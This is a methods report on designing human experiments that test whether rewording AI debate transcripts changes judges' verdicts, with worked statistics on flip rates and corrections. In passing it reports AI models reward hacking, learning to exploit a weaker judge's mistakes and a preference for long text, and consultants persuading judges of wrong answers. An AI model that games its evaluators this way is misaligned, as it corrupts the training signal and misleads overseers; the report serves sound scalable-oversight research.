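# Designing human-subject experiments that test whether small changes to a transcript change judges' verdicts

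## What the experiment tests and why it matters

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that looks for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot do or check unaided. Several of its methods end with a person, the judge, reading a transcript in which AI systems argue about a question and deciding which of two answers is right. That decision is the verdict. Researchers often use a language model instead of a person because models are cheaper. This report calls such a model a "model judge" and uses "judge" alone to mean a human.

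A rewording experiment tests whether judges' verdicts depend on the phrasing of a transcript as well as its content. The experimenter makes an edit to a sentence or two that is meant to preserve the meaning, then checks whether verdicts change. The edit is called a perturbation, and the original and edited versions are called paired transcripts. If verdicts change, an AI system trained to win them can win more through phrasing alone.

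### Debate and consultancy

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a game between two AI systems. Each system answers a question, and the two then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each system has a reason to expose the flaws in its opponent's case. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. One system answers "Alaska" and the other "Bali". The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge can weigh the objection and the reply even if she knows little about either place. The scheme depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues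 treat as an empirical question in any particular setting.

In consultancy, a single system, the consultant, argues for one answer without an opponent, and the judge questions it before deciding. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, made their consultants defend the wrong answer half the time. They meant this as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method in which people rate a model's outputs and the model learns to produce highly rated ones. If raters cannot tell true outputs from ones that only sound true, the model learns to produce outputs that sound true. In a variant called open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to defend. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested it with model judges and found them equally convinced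 whether the consultant had chosen the right answer or the wrong one.

In an invented example, a judge's verdict changes after one sentence of a debate is reworded. Two systems argue about whether an algal bloom or a leak from a paint factory killed the fish in a lake. The first blames the bloom and cites a biologist's low oxygen reading. The second blames the leak and replies, "The biologist measured the oxygen after the fish had died, so the reading is weak evidence about the cause." The judge reads the debate and picks the bloom. Some weeks later she picks the leak after reading the same debate with that sentence reworded: "The reading is weak evidence about the cause, since the biologist measured the oxygen after the fish had died."

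Both sentences give the same fact and draw the same conclusion from it. A flip occurs when a judge gives different verdicts on two readings of the same case. One flip proves little, because the judge may have been close to undecided and might have changed her mind on rereading the unchanged original. Most of the difficulty in designing these experiments comes from that possibility.

### Two uses of a verdict

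Researchers use judges' verdicts to test whether a method of oversight works. They choose questions with known answers, hide the answers from the judges, and count how often the judges get them right. In a study by Michael and colleagues, judges answered questions about short stories they had not read, relying on the arguments and on quotations the debaters chose to reveal. They were right 84% of the time in debates between humans and 74% of the time in consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the difference disappeared. Each debate in a study like this has only one wording. If another, equally faithful wording would have led to different verdicts, then part of the measured score is due to the wording, and part of the gap between two methods may be too.

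Verdicts matter more when they also serve as a training signal. In the original proposal, the systems learn by playing against copies of themselves, with the verdict as the reward. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues suggested collecting human verdicts on some debates and training a second model to predict the verdict on the rest. If the human judges favor certain phrasings, the second model can learn that preference.

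The best evidence on how much harm such patterns do comes from model judges. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems and rewarded it according to the verdicts of a weaker model judge. When the model only had to present a solution, its reward rose while its accuracy fell, because it was learning to exploit the judge's mistakes. Adding a critic, played by the same model, slowed this greatly. But in early runs the critic's output grew steadily longer, and it won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long text. Word limits of up to 150 words stopped that. The result shows that a surface feature can become a winning strategy when verdicts are used as rewards. It does not carry over directly to human judges, who may not share this weakness or may have others.

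Some wrong verdicts do more harm than others. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied a format in which the model judge accepts or rejects one proposed answer. They point out that accepting a wrong answer teaches the model being trained that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward. In that format, a phrasing that makes judges more accepting is more harmful than one that makes them more suspicious.

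Not every flipped verdict gives a debater something to exploit. A post on systematic human error in debate from UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, models a human answer as a random draw, so the same question can get different answers on different occasions. A protocol can correct for this noise by sampling enough answers. Systematic error persists however often the question is repeated, so the protocol has to get around it by asking different questions.

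Sensitivity to wording could be random or systematic. If a phrase moves some judges toward one answer and some toward the other, with no pattern that a debater could learn, averaging over judges cancels the effect. If the phrase moves most judges the same way, a debater can learn to use it, and averaging makes the effect easier to learn. In the mathematics experiment of Kenton and colleagues, the reward was the average of eight votes by the model judge on each transcript, but the model trained without a critic still learned to exploit the judge.

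### Accuracy, agreement and stability

Three properties of a judge are easily confused. Accuracy is the share of her verdicts that are correct. Agreement is the share of transcripts on which she and another judge reach the same verdict. Stability under rewording is her tendency to keep the same verdict when only the wording changes.

Imagine ten debates, each in an original and a reworded version, and three judges who read all twenty transcripts.

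| Judge | Right on the originals | Right on the reworded versions | Debates with a changed verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0 |
| Ben | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 4 |
| Carla | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 4 |

Ana gets the same six debates wrong in both wordings. Her verdicts are stable but mostly wrong, perhaps because she sides with whichever debater cites more figures, a habit that rewording doesn't affect. Ben misses debates 1 and 2 in the original wording and debates 3 and 4 in the new one. He changes his verdict on four of the ten debates, but his accuracy stays at 80%, so a study that reported only accuracy would find no effect of rewording. Carla gives the same verdict as Ben on every transcript, so she is just as unstable, as one would expect if the same phrases sway them both.

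Accuracy and stability do constrain each other somewhat. When there are two answers and one of them is right, every flip contains exactly one wrong verdict. Write *a₁* and *a₂* for a judge's accuracy on the two versions, *f* for her flip rate (the share of repeated readings that end in a flip) and *w* for the share of debates she gets wrong both times. Counting her errors in two ways gives

(1 − *a₁*) + (1 − *a₂*) = *f* + 2*w*.

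For Ben this is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 + 0, and for Ana 0.6 + 0.6 = 0 + 1.2. Since *w* cannot be negative, the flip rate is at most 2 − *a₁* − *a₂*, and average accuracy over the two versions is at most 1 − *f*/2. Frequent flips therefore limit accuracy, but judges who never flip can still be inaccurate. If the judges who scored 84% in the story debates also scored 84% on a reworded set, their flip rate could be anywhere from zero to 32%.

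The same bound makes stability matter even to someone who only wants accurate verdicts. Scalable oversight is for questions whose answers nobody can look up, so accuracy on those questions can't be measured. The flip rate can be measured without knowing the answers. If judges flip on 30% of cases, at least 15% of their verdicts are wrong. The bound holds whatever causes the flips, including plain inconsistency, so it does not by itself show that the wording caused them.

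### What studies with human judges have measured

Human studies of debate have mostly measured accuracy, or bias in a stated direction. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran 507 people through five variants of debate and consultancy on little-known scientific and technological developments. In the basic debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% before reading to 57.6% after. In consultancy it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance. Participants changed their verdicts after reading a debate, which is expected because debates are meant to change minds. Each person saw only one debate, which kept one case from influencing judgments of another, but the study therefore can't show how many participants would have decided the same way on a second reading.

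Other studies have examined judges' existing beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 and measured their accuracy, reversals of belief and changes in confidence. When a consultant argued against a judge's initial belief, overall accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7%, and among judges with mainstream views it fell from 65.5% to 52.6%. In the one direct test of rhetoric, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) planted persuasive devices in one side of debates about detective stories, and verdicts moved toward that side.

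*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) studied judges who already know the model's answer. It gave 106 freelancers 48 two-option questions each, on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Participants first stated a probability for each option. They then saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was usually right, and stated their probabilities again. After about twenty minutes of online research, they gave a final judgement. Half of them also received a list of research questions, written by the model, to help them check its answer.

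The guidance did not help. Participants who had it were right 73% of the time and the others 74%, while the model's own answers were right 75% of the time. More troublingly, participants trusted the model's answer more after doing research meant to verify it, even when the answer was wrong, though the increase was smaller in those cases. Their written explanations suggest that this happened because many found nothing that contradicted the model and took this as support. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and longer version of the paper, includes a separate study of 192 people in which reading arguments for both answers improved accuracy on the questions that the model got wrong, which mildly supports the two-sided format.

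This design comes closer than the others to a repeated measurement, because the same person judged the same question three times. But the person received new information before each new judgement, so changes in the verdict cannot be counted as instability. To measure stability, an experiment must give judges two versions of a transcript with the same information and compare how often their verdicts flip with the retest flip rate, which is how often they flip after reading exactly the same text twice. No preprint available by early October 2026 appears to report both rates for human judges of debate transcripts, though a study published only elsewhere might.

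Researchers have made comparable measurements on models. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports per-item flip rates of roughly 3% to 8% for two model judges across ten identical re-runs of about 80 prompts. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) compares paraphrase with plain repetition. On one benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a concordance score (1 is the maximum) of 0.74 under repetition and 0.13 under paraphrase, while GPT-4o had 0.68 under repetition and 0.74 under paraphrase. Without the repetition score, a reader might attribute GPT-4o's shortfall under paraphrase to the rewording, even though repetition alone produced a slightly larger one.

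An experimenter who wants that comparison for people has to make several decisions in order, because each one limits the next. The first is what to estimate. A flip rate requires judges who read a case twice, while a shift in the share of verdicts for one side does not. The experimenter then prepares the paired transcripts and runs a separate check that the edits kept the meaning, before any judge in the main study sees them. The next decision is whether each judge reads one version or both and, if both, how long to wait between readings and in what order to show them. That choice affects recruitment, since a specialist willing to return for a second session is harder to find than a crowdworker who reads once. The number of judges, transcripts and verdicts needed depends partly on how consistent the recruits are. Before data collection starts, the experimenter should write down the rules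 for counting verdicts and handling dropouts, along with the claims about debate that each possible result would support.

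## Choosing the number to estimate: verdict changes beyond ordinary inconsistency

Suppose 100 judges each read a debate in its original wording and give a verdict. Some time later, they read a reworded version and give another. The two verdicts place each judge in one of four cells.

| | Picks A on the reworded version | Picks B on the reworded version | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks A on the original | 30 | 20 | 50 |
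| Picks B on the original | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Forty of the 100 judges changed their verdict, so the flip rate is 40%. The net shift is the change in one side's share of verdicts when the wording changes. Here it is zero, because the 20 judges who moved from A to B cancel out the 20 who moved from B to A. If 40 judges had moved from A to B and none had moved back, the flip rate would still be 40%, but A's share of verdicts would have fallen by 40 percentage points.

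If a share *b* of judges change their verdict from A to B and a share *c* change from B to A, the flip rate is *b* + *c* and the net shift toward A is *c* − *b*. The size of the net shift therefore never exceeds the flip rate. The net shift depends only on the share of judges who choose A under each version, so researchers can estimate it from judges who each read only one version.

To average a net shift over many debates, you have to choose which side to count it toward. The labels A and B are usually arbitrary. Suppose a rewording gains its speaker 10 points in every debate, and that speaker argues for A in half the debates and for B in the other half. The shifts average to zero if you count them toward A, but to 10 points if you count them toward the side whose statement changed. Counting them toward the correct answer gives the change in accuracy. The side whose statement changed is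 the best default, since the worry about debate is that a speaker can win through phrasing.

Some of those 40 judges would also have flipped on rereading the original, so the experimenter subtracts retest flips. The excess flip rate is the flip rate across versions minus the average of the two versions' retest flip rates. If 36% of judges flip after reading the original twice and 40% flip after reading the reworded version twice, the average is 38%. The flip rate across versions is 40%, so the rewording accounts for an excess of 2 points.

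A raw count of changed verdicts can be misleading, as an experiment on model judges illustrates. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, had seven language models judge whether computer programs were correct, then showed each model the others' verdicts and reasons. After one such round, the share of programs with a unanimous verdict rose from 39.5% to 95.2%. On a matched set of programs, prompting the models to look again without showing them the others' responses reproduced 79.6% of that rise, and the models changed nearly as many verdicts. Without this control, anyone counting changed verdicts would have wrongly attributed most of them to persuasion. However, a prompt to reconsider is a stronger push than plain rereading, and people may behave differently from models.

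### How often people change an answer when nothing has changed

The best guide to how high debate judges' retest flip rate might be comes from other tasks in which people choose between two options. In a conjoint survey, a respondent sees two profiles side by side, such as two political candidates, and picks one. Both profiles list the same attributes (party, experience, position on the economy), and the researcher randomizes the values. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, reran eight published political science studies of this kind, on subjects including housing developments, climate agreements and immigration. Each of 3,289 American respondents took two of the studies. In each study, the respondent made five choices and then a sixth, which repeated the first with the left and right profiles swapped.

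When asked the same question twice, moments apart, respondents picked the same profile both times in 77% of cases on average, with a range from 73.0% to 80.7% across the eight studies. Clayton and colleagues round this to "about 75%", which is halfway between the 50% expected from coin tosses and perfect consistency. Carelessness is probably not the main reason for the inconsistency, because the researchers had already dropped everyone who failed an attention check.

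People answer simpler questions more consistently. In a separate survey with about a week between rounds, respondents repeated 79.5% of their conjoint choices but between 86.7% and 97.4% of their answers to direct questions about party preference, the size of government and affirmative action. A debate verdict is more like a conjoint choice, since the judge has to weigh considerations that point in different directions, so 20% to 25% is a better planning guess for the retest flip rate than 5%. The rate could be lower for debates because a judge may well remember a debate and her verdict on it, whereas none of the 9,472 respondents in the project's surveys reported noticing the repeated question.

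Experts working on questions with a right answer are more consistent, but they still change some of their decisions. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) retested 72 examiners about seven months after an earlier study. Each examiner compared 25 pairs of prints they had already judged, without being told that the pairs were repeats. One print in each pair was of the kind found at a crime scene, and the other came from a known finger. Examiners could decide that the prints came from the same finger (an identification), that they came from different fingers (an exclusion), or that the comparison was inconclusive. They repeated 89.1% of their identifications and 90.1% of their exclusions.

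Before comparing a pair of prints, the examiner also had to decide whether the crime-scene print was good enough to identify anyone. Sorting those decisions into yes and no gives a table like the one for the debate judges, but with real numbers and no edit.

| | Good enough at retest | Not good enough at retest |
|---|---|---|
| Good enough at first | 801 | 59 |
| Not good enough at first | 85 | 458 |

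The flip rate is 144 out of 1,403, or about 10%. The share of prints that examiners accepted also had a small net rise, from 61.3% to 63.2%, although the images were the same. If every judge in a rewording experiment read the original first, a drift like this would look like an effect of the wording. Most of the inconsistency appeared well before seven months had passed. When examiners happened to see a print twice within the first test, typically a week apart, they repeated 92.2% of these yes-or-no decisions, compared with 89.7% after seven months.

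Hard cases account for much of the inconsistency. Examiners rated the difficulty of each comparison, and they repeated 92% of the identifications they had called easy or moderate but only 69% of those they had called difficult. For exclusions, the figures were 88% and 70%. The changes also clustered on particular image pairs. Examiners had at first agreed unanimously about whether to make an identification on 257 of the 389 pairs that came from the same finger. At retest, at least one examiner changed that decision on only 2 of those 257 pairs, but on 44 of the other 132. Disagreement between examiners was thus a good predictor of which pairs individual examiners would change their minds about. This is useful for planning, because a pilot can measure disagreement between judges without having anyone read the same transcript twice.

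The figure of roughly 90% does not apply directly to debate judges, because the examiners had a third option, "no conclusion". Of 265 correct identifications, 20 changed to "no conclusion" at retest and only 9 to exclusions. Of 470 correct exclusions, 44 changed to "no conclusion" and none to an identification. A judge who must pick one of two answers cannot choose "no conclusion", so some of her borderline cases will end in reversals.

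Ulery and colleagues also deliberately retested 226 wrong exclusions, in which an examiner had ruled out a finger that in fact matched. Examiners repeated only 30% of them. Many of these errors were presumably slips or close calls, which examiners tend to correct on a second look. An experimenter who retests judges only on the debates they got wrong would also see many verdicts change, and might attribute this to whatever changed between the readings. The choice of debates for a retest should not depend on the first verdict. Ulery and colleagues kept the selected errors separate from the randomly chosen pairs, and declined to report one overall repeat rate because it would have reflected the mix of cases they had chosen.

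Clayton and colleagues, by contrast, found no systematic pattern of less consistent choices when profiles were wordier, less coherent or more alike. In one experiment, they estimated consistency separately for 48 pairs of news articles in two samples of respondents. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of only 0.23, which chance could explain. Estimates for different types of respondent had a correlation of 0.85, so some types of respondent were reliably less consistent than others.

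The two findings are compatible if the difficulty of a political choice depends mostly on how the profiles match the respondent's own values. The same pair can then be a toss-up for one voter and obvious to another, a difference that averaging over voters hides. A smudged fingerprint, by contrast, is hard for every examiner to read. Debates over factual questions are probably more like fingerprints, but that is a guess, which is one reason to measure how often judges change their verdicts on retest with the experiment's own debates instead of using a rate from another study.

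People paid to label text are about as inconsistent as the survey respondents. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) asked crowdworkers to label 50 items for each of four tasks, such as judging whether a message was offensive or whether one sentence followed from another, and to label the same items again two weeks later. The 16 who finished both rounds repeated 74.2% of their labels, and task averages ranged from 69.2% to 80.5%. The researchers had picked items on which earlier annotators disagreed, which lowers these figures. Still, a few careless workers don't explain the inconsistency, since individual annotators' repeat rates ranged only from 67.5% to 81.5%.

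The closest match to a debate verdict is a small retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026). Ten people chose between two AI-written answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, and three days later judged the same pairs again with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. The other 32% includes cases where the second judgement was "about the same", so full reversals were somewhat less common. When people had first called one answer much better, they chose it again 73.9% of the time, compared with 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. With so few cases that gap could be chance, but it is consistent with the examiners' difficulty ratings. It is also a reason to ask judges how confident they are, which takes little effort.

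Consistency can be high when the task leaves little to judgement. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), the author labelled the grammar of formulaic medieval Latin documents, and when the same word sequences came up again weeks or months later, the part-of-speech labels matched 99.3% of the time. Rating scales can also make people look more consistent than verdicts do. Annotators in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) rated pairs of responses on a five-point scale, and when they rated some of the pairs again, their ratings moved by an average of only 0.21 to 0.33 points. But a small move can still change the verdict if a judge goes from barely favoring A to barely favoring B.

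Few researchers have measured any of this for text. Abercrombie and colleagues searched more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that reported how often annotators agreed with themselves, though many of the others had no use for the number. One obstacle is cost, because retesting means paying again for a judgement the researcher already has. Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, proposes a cheaper check, which is whether an annotator who prefers the first text to the second and the second to the third also prefers the first to the third. A debate with two answers has no third item to compare, so debate studies have to pay for a second reading. Even with three items, an annotator who chose at random and could not declare ties would pass the check 75% of the time.

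### Why the excess flip rate is a squared shift

If we treat a verdict as partly random, we can calculate how often a judge will flip on retest. Her choice probability on the original, *p*, is the probability that she picks A on one reading of it. Over two readings, she picks A and then B with probability *p*(1 − *p*), and B and then A with the same probability, so her retest flip rate is 2*p*(1 − *p*). This rate is 9.5% when *p* is 0.95 and peaks at 50% when *p* is 0.5, which is why hard cases produce so many flips.

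Now let *q* be her choice probability on the reworded version. The flip rate across versions is

*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*) = *p* + *q* − 2*pq*.

The average of her two retest flip rates, 2*p*(1 − *p*) and 2*q*(1 − *q*), is

*p* + *q* − *p*² − *q*².

Subtracting the average from the flip rate across versions leaves

*p*² − 2*pq* + *q*² = (*p* − *q*)².

The excess flip rate is the square of the shift in a judge's choice probability. This assumes that her two readings are independent, which is false if she remembers her first verdict and repeats it.

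A judge who picks A with probability 0.7 on the original transcript and 0.5 on the reworded version will give different verdicts on the two versions 50% of the time. If she judged the same version twice, her verdicts would differ 42% of the time on the original and 50% on the reworded version, an average of 46%. The rewording lowers the probability that she picks A by 20 percentage points, enough to decide many debates, but raises the flip rate only 4 points above that average.

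The reason is that a shift adds flips in one direction and removes them in the other. With only ordinary inconsistency, at the average of her two retest rates, this judge would move from A to B 23% of the time and from B to A equally often. Across versions, she moves from A to B 35% of the time and from B to A 15% of the time, which is 12 points more in one direction and 8 points fewer in the other. The difference between these two rates is the full 20-point shift, but their sum is 50%, only 4 points above the 46% expected from ordinary inconsistency.

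Smaller shifts produce very few excess flips. A 10-point shift produces 1 point of excess flips, and a 5-point shift produces a quarter of a point, which would take an extremely large study to detect.

Retesting only the original saves money, but the comparison is then between *p* + *q* − 2*pq* and 2*p*(1 − *p*). The difference is (*q* − *p*)(1 − 2*p*), which can be positive or negative.

| *p* on the original | *q* on the reworded version | Flip rate across versions | Retest, original | Retest, reworded | Excess flip rate | Across versions minus retest of the original |
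|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 50% | 42% | 50% | 4 points | +8 points |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 34% | 42% | 18% | 4 points | −8 points |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 50% | 50% | 42% | 4 points | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 82% | 18% | 18% | 64 points | +64 points |

The top three rows contain the same 20-point shift. Depending on where the judge started, a researcher with only the original's retest rate would report that the rewording had twice its true effect on flips, reduced flips, or did nothing. In the second row, the rewording made the judge more decided, so she flipped less across versions than she did on the original alone, and the rewording would appear to have stabilized her. The experiment therefore needs a retest group for each version.

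The researcher also cannot skip the retest and compute the retest flip rate from the overall share of verdicts. If half the judges always pick A and half always pick B, the share for A is 50%, and putting 0.5 into the formula predicts a flip rate of 50%, but the true rate is zero because no judge changes their verdict. The formula applies to one judge and one version, so the researcher needs the same judges to read the same version again to distinguish disagreement between judges from inconsistency within each judge.

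### Net shift or excess flip rate

For a whole study, the excess flip rate is the average of (*p* − *q*)² over judges and debates, provided that chance decides who gets the same version twice and who gets both versions. An average of squares equals the square of the average plus the variance, so

excess flip rate = (net shift)² + variance of the individual shifts.

Suppose the excess flip rate is 4 points. If the net shift is 20 points, the variance is zero, so the phrase moved every judge by the same amount. If the net shift is zero, the phrase moved judges by a typical 20 points, some toward one side and some toward the other, which the net shift alone would not show.

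If a phrase changes as many verdicts against a debater as in their favor, a debater who uses it every time gains nothing. But if the phrase helps in debates about medicine and hurts in debates about law, or helps with judges of a recognizable type, a debater can learn to use it only where it works. An excess flip rate well above the squared net shift is a reason to look for such patterns.

The excess flip rate alone cannot distinguish many judges who each shift slightly from a few who reverse completely. Suppose 4% of judges always pick A on the original and B on the reworded version, and everyone else is unaffected. The excess flip rate is again 4 points, but the net shift is now 4 points instead of 20, so using both numbers narrows the possibilities.

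The net shift is the better main result for most experiments. It shows directly whether a debater gains from using a phrase, it has a direction, and it does not square small effects, as the excess flip rate does. The excess flip rate is worth the extra effort when the researcher suspects that effects cancel across judges or cases, or wants to claim that wording has little influence on anyone. A net shift near zero does not support that claim, because opposite effects can cancel.

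Both numbers depend on which debates the study uses. Suppose a phrase multiplies the odds of a verdict for A by 1.5. A judge with a 50% chance of choosing A moves to 60%, while a judge with a 95% chance moves only to 96.6%. The excess flip rate is 1 point for the first judge and about 0.03 points for the second. Judges would therefore look stable in a study built on easy debates, even if the same phrase could swing every close one. This matters because oversight methods exist largely for questions that are hard for the judge. Researchers should report results by difficulty, ideally using ratings made before the judges saw a reworded version.

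### Correcting for random answer-swapping

Clayton and colleagues describe inconsistency in a different way, which leads to a correction for the net shift. In their model each respondent has a fixed preference but reports the opposite with some probability *τ*, the swap rate. Two answers to an identical question agree if both are faithful or both are swapped, so

agreement = (1 − *τ*)² + *τ*² = 1 − 2*τ*(1 − *τ*).

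Solving for the swap rate gives

*τ* = (1 − √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2.

Agreement of 0.75 implies a swap rate of about 0.146. Roughly one recorded answer in seven is the opposite of what the respondent prefers.

Swaps pull every percentage toward 50, which shrinks the differences between them. Suppose 60% of judges truly favor A after reading the original and 50% do after reading the reworded version. With a swap rate *τ* of 0.146, the recorded shares are 57.1% and 50%, so a true net shift of 10 points appears as 7.1. The recorded shift is the true shift multiplied by 1 − 2*τ*, here about 0.71, and dividing by that factor recovers the true shift. The excess flip rate is the share of judges who truly changed their preference multiplied by the square of that factor, here about 0.5. If 10% truly changed, the excess would be 5 points, on top of a retest flip rate of 25%.

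Whether to apply the correction depends on the question. An AI system in training is rewarded according to the verdicts judges actually give, swaps included, so the uncorrected net shift measures what it can gain from a phrase. The corrected figure estimates how many judges the phrase persuaded, which is useful for a theory of persuasion and for guessing what would happen if judges took more care. It is also less certain, because dividing by 0.71 widens the margin of error by about 40%, even before allowing for uncertainty in the swap rate. A study should give the uncorrected figure first.

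The correction assumes that the swap rate is unrelated to which answer the respondent prefers, and using one factor for both versions also assumes that their swap rates are equal. Clayton and colleagues have good evidence that consistency hardly varied with the content of their profiles, but a reworded argument could easily differ from the original in how hard it is to follow. Suppose 80% of judges favor A on both versions, but the swap rate is 0.1 on the original and 0.2 on a clumsier rewording. The recorded share for A falls from 74% to 68%, although nobody's preference has changed. Retesting would reveal the difference in swap rates, with flip rates of 18% for the original and 32% for the rewording. The 6-point shift still matters for training because it helps the debater with the weaker case, even though it comes from confusion instead of persuasion.

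The correction can also recover too little of the true shift when judges swap mostly on hard debates and the wording has its effect there too. Suppose judges never swap on the easy half of the debates and swap a quarter of the time on the hard half, and the rewording moves 20% of judges on the hard debates and none on the easy ones. The true net shift over all debates is 10 points, but the recorded shift is 10 points on the hard debates and zero on the easy ones, or 5 overall. Average agreement is about 0.81, which implies a factor of 0.79 and a corrected shift of 6.3 points, so the correction recovers only about a quarter of the missing 5 points. Applying it separately to easy and hard debates would give the correct 10 points.

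The correction matters most when comparing groups of judges. If specialists agree with themselves 90% of the time and crowdworkers 75%, a phrase that truly wins over 10% of each group will have a measured effect of 8.9 percentage points among the specialists and 7.1 among the crowdworkers. The specialists would look more easily swayed, though they are only more consistent. Clayton and colleagues corrected 1,870 differences between subgroups in their eight studies. About 82% of the differences grew, 12% shrank and 5% changed sign.

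## Building the paired transcripts

### Choosing questions and fixing the text

The first step is to set rules for choosing questions. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had people judge debates between language models about science-fiction stories the judges had not read. They kept a question only if every earlier reader with unlimited time had answered it correctly and called it unambiguous, and if fewer than half of the readers given 45 seconds with the story had got it right. They also used each story only once, so that judges could not carry knowledge of a story from one debate to the next. These rules left only 200 questions for all their human experiments, so a rewording study with similar rules may run short of debates.

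The judge should not know the answer beforehand either, because she can then ignore the transcript, and an unchanged verdict would not show whether the wording matters. Carro and colleagues chose little-known developments partly for this reason.

None of these rules ensures that a debate is close. The judges in Khan's study picked the right answer in 88% of debates, so many of those debates were probably too lopsided to reveal much about wording. The experimenter can run a pilot to sort the candidate debates by how much judges disagree about the original transcripts. She then samples at random within each level of disagreement and records how common that level is in the full pool, so she can include extra close debates and still weight the results to represent the pool.

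Next, the experimenter fixes each debate as static text. Khan and colleagues ran debates in two forms. In static debate, the judge reads a finished transcript and decides. In interactive debate, the judge can comment or ask a question after each round, and both debaters see it.

If judges interact with the debaters live, the paired transcripts will differ by more than the intended edit. Suppose one judge reads the original lake debate and asks when the biologist measured the oxygen, while another reads the reworded version and asks how much paint leaked. The next round builds on the debaters' answers, and by the end the two transcripts differ by whole paragraphs. Having both judges ask the same questions would not solve the problem, because each model rereads the exchange before writing its next turn, so an edit in round one can change everything that follows. A difference in verdicts would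 then combine the effects of the edit and the new arguments.

Experimenters can solve this problem by letting the debate finish and then editing a copy of the transcript. They can do the same with consultancy. For their static version of consultancy, Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo question the consultant, then gave human judges the finished conversation.

Static text seems to have little downside, since Khan and colleagues found the same accuracy for static and interactive debate. But wording could still affect verdicts more in one format than the other. A judge who can ask what a confusing sentence means may be harder to sway with it, so results from static transcripts may not apply to live debates.

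### Kinds of edit

Edits differ in how easily they change the meaning by accident. The table runs roughly from the safest to the riskiest.

| Kind of edit | Example | What it can change unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Typography and punctuation | "The residents, who drank the water, fell ill" loses its commas | Emphasis, or which people a clause describes (here, all the residents become some of them) |
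| Synonym replacement | "The biologist said" becomes "The biologist claimed" | Doubt or approval, the strength of a claim, the sense of a technical term |
| Sentence paraphrase | "The tests did not show a leak" becomes "The tests showed there was no leak" | Hedges, the reach of "not" and "only", who did what |
| Reordering of points | The strongest evidence moves to the front | Emphasis, an implied sequence of events, what "this" refers to |
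| Length or tone | A blunt sentence becomes longer and more polite | Amount of detail, apparent confidence, apparent effort |

Even small typographical edits can affect results. *Brittlebench* (2026), a test of how language models react to altered prompts, found that typos and spacing changes lowered accuracy by several points even for the largest models it covered. People may overlook a stray space, but a typo can make a debater look careless, so it is a different treatment from a neutral punctuation change.

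Length needs a limit because it can influence judges by itself. Khan and colleagues found that model judges favored longer arguments, and they rejected any argument shorter than 70 words or longer than 150. Of the 16 human judges who answered their survey, 56% said longer arguments were easier to judge. A paraphrase that makes a turn a third longer therefore tests length as well as wording.

Changes in tone are the hardest to separate from changes in content. Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, made patients' messages sound unsure by telling a model to add words such as "possibly" and "maybe". That can be reasonable for a patient describing worries, but a debater who says "possibly" has made a weaker claim. The rewriting instructions in *Style over Substance?* (2026), which concerns language models as peer reviewers, ask for more cautious wording without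 any change in the strength of the claims, and these two demands conflict. A study of confident tone is worth doing, but it measures how judges respond to expressed confidence, and the experimenter should describe it that way.

Sentence paraphrase is the natural choice for a first study because it resembles the choices debaters make all the time, and the experimenter can compare the versions clause by clause. Here is a three-sentence argument from the side that blames the factory, with two paraphrases.

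| Original | Acceptable paraphrase | Paraphrase that drops a hedge |
|---|---|---|
| The factory's tank lost about 400 litres of solvent on Monday. | On Monday, the factory's tank lost about 400 litres of solvent. | On Monday, the factory's tank lost about 400 litres of solvent. |
| Some of it probably reached the lake through the storm drain. | Some of that solvent probably got into the lake through the storm drain. | Some of that solvent got into the lake through the storm drain. |
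| Dead fish appeared near the drain's outlet on Tuesday. | On Tuesday, dead fish appeared near the drain's outlet. | On Tuesday, dead fish appeared near the drain's outlet. |

The two paraphrases differ by the word "probably". The debater who uses it is inferring that solvent reached the lake, and her opponent can object that nobody tested the water, whereas leaving it out turns the inference into a report of fact. If more judges blame the factory after reading the version without "probably", they are responding sensibly to a stronger claim, and the experimenter would be wrong to count this as an effect of wording.

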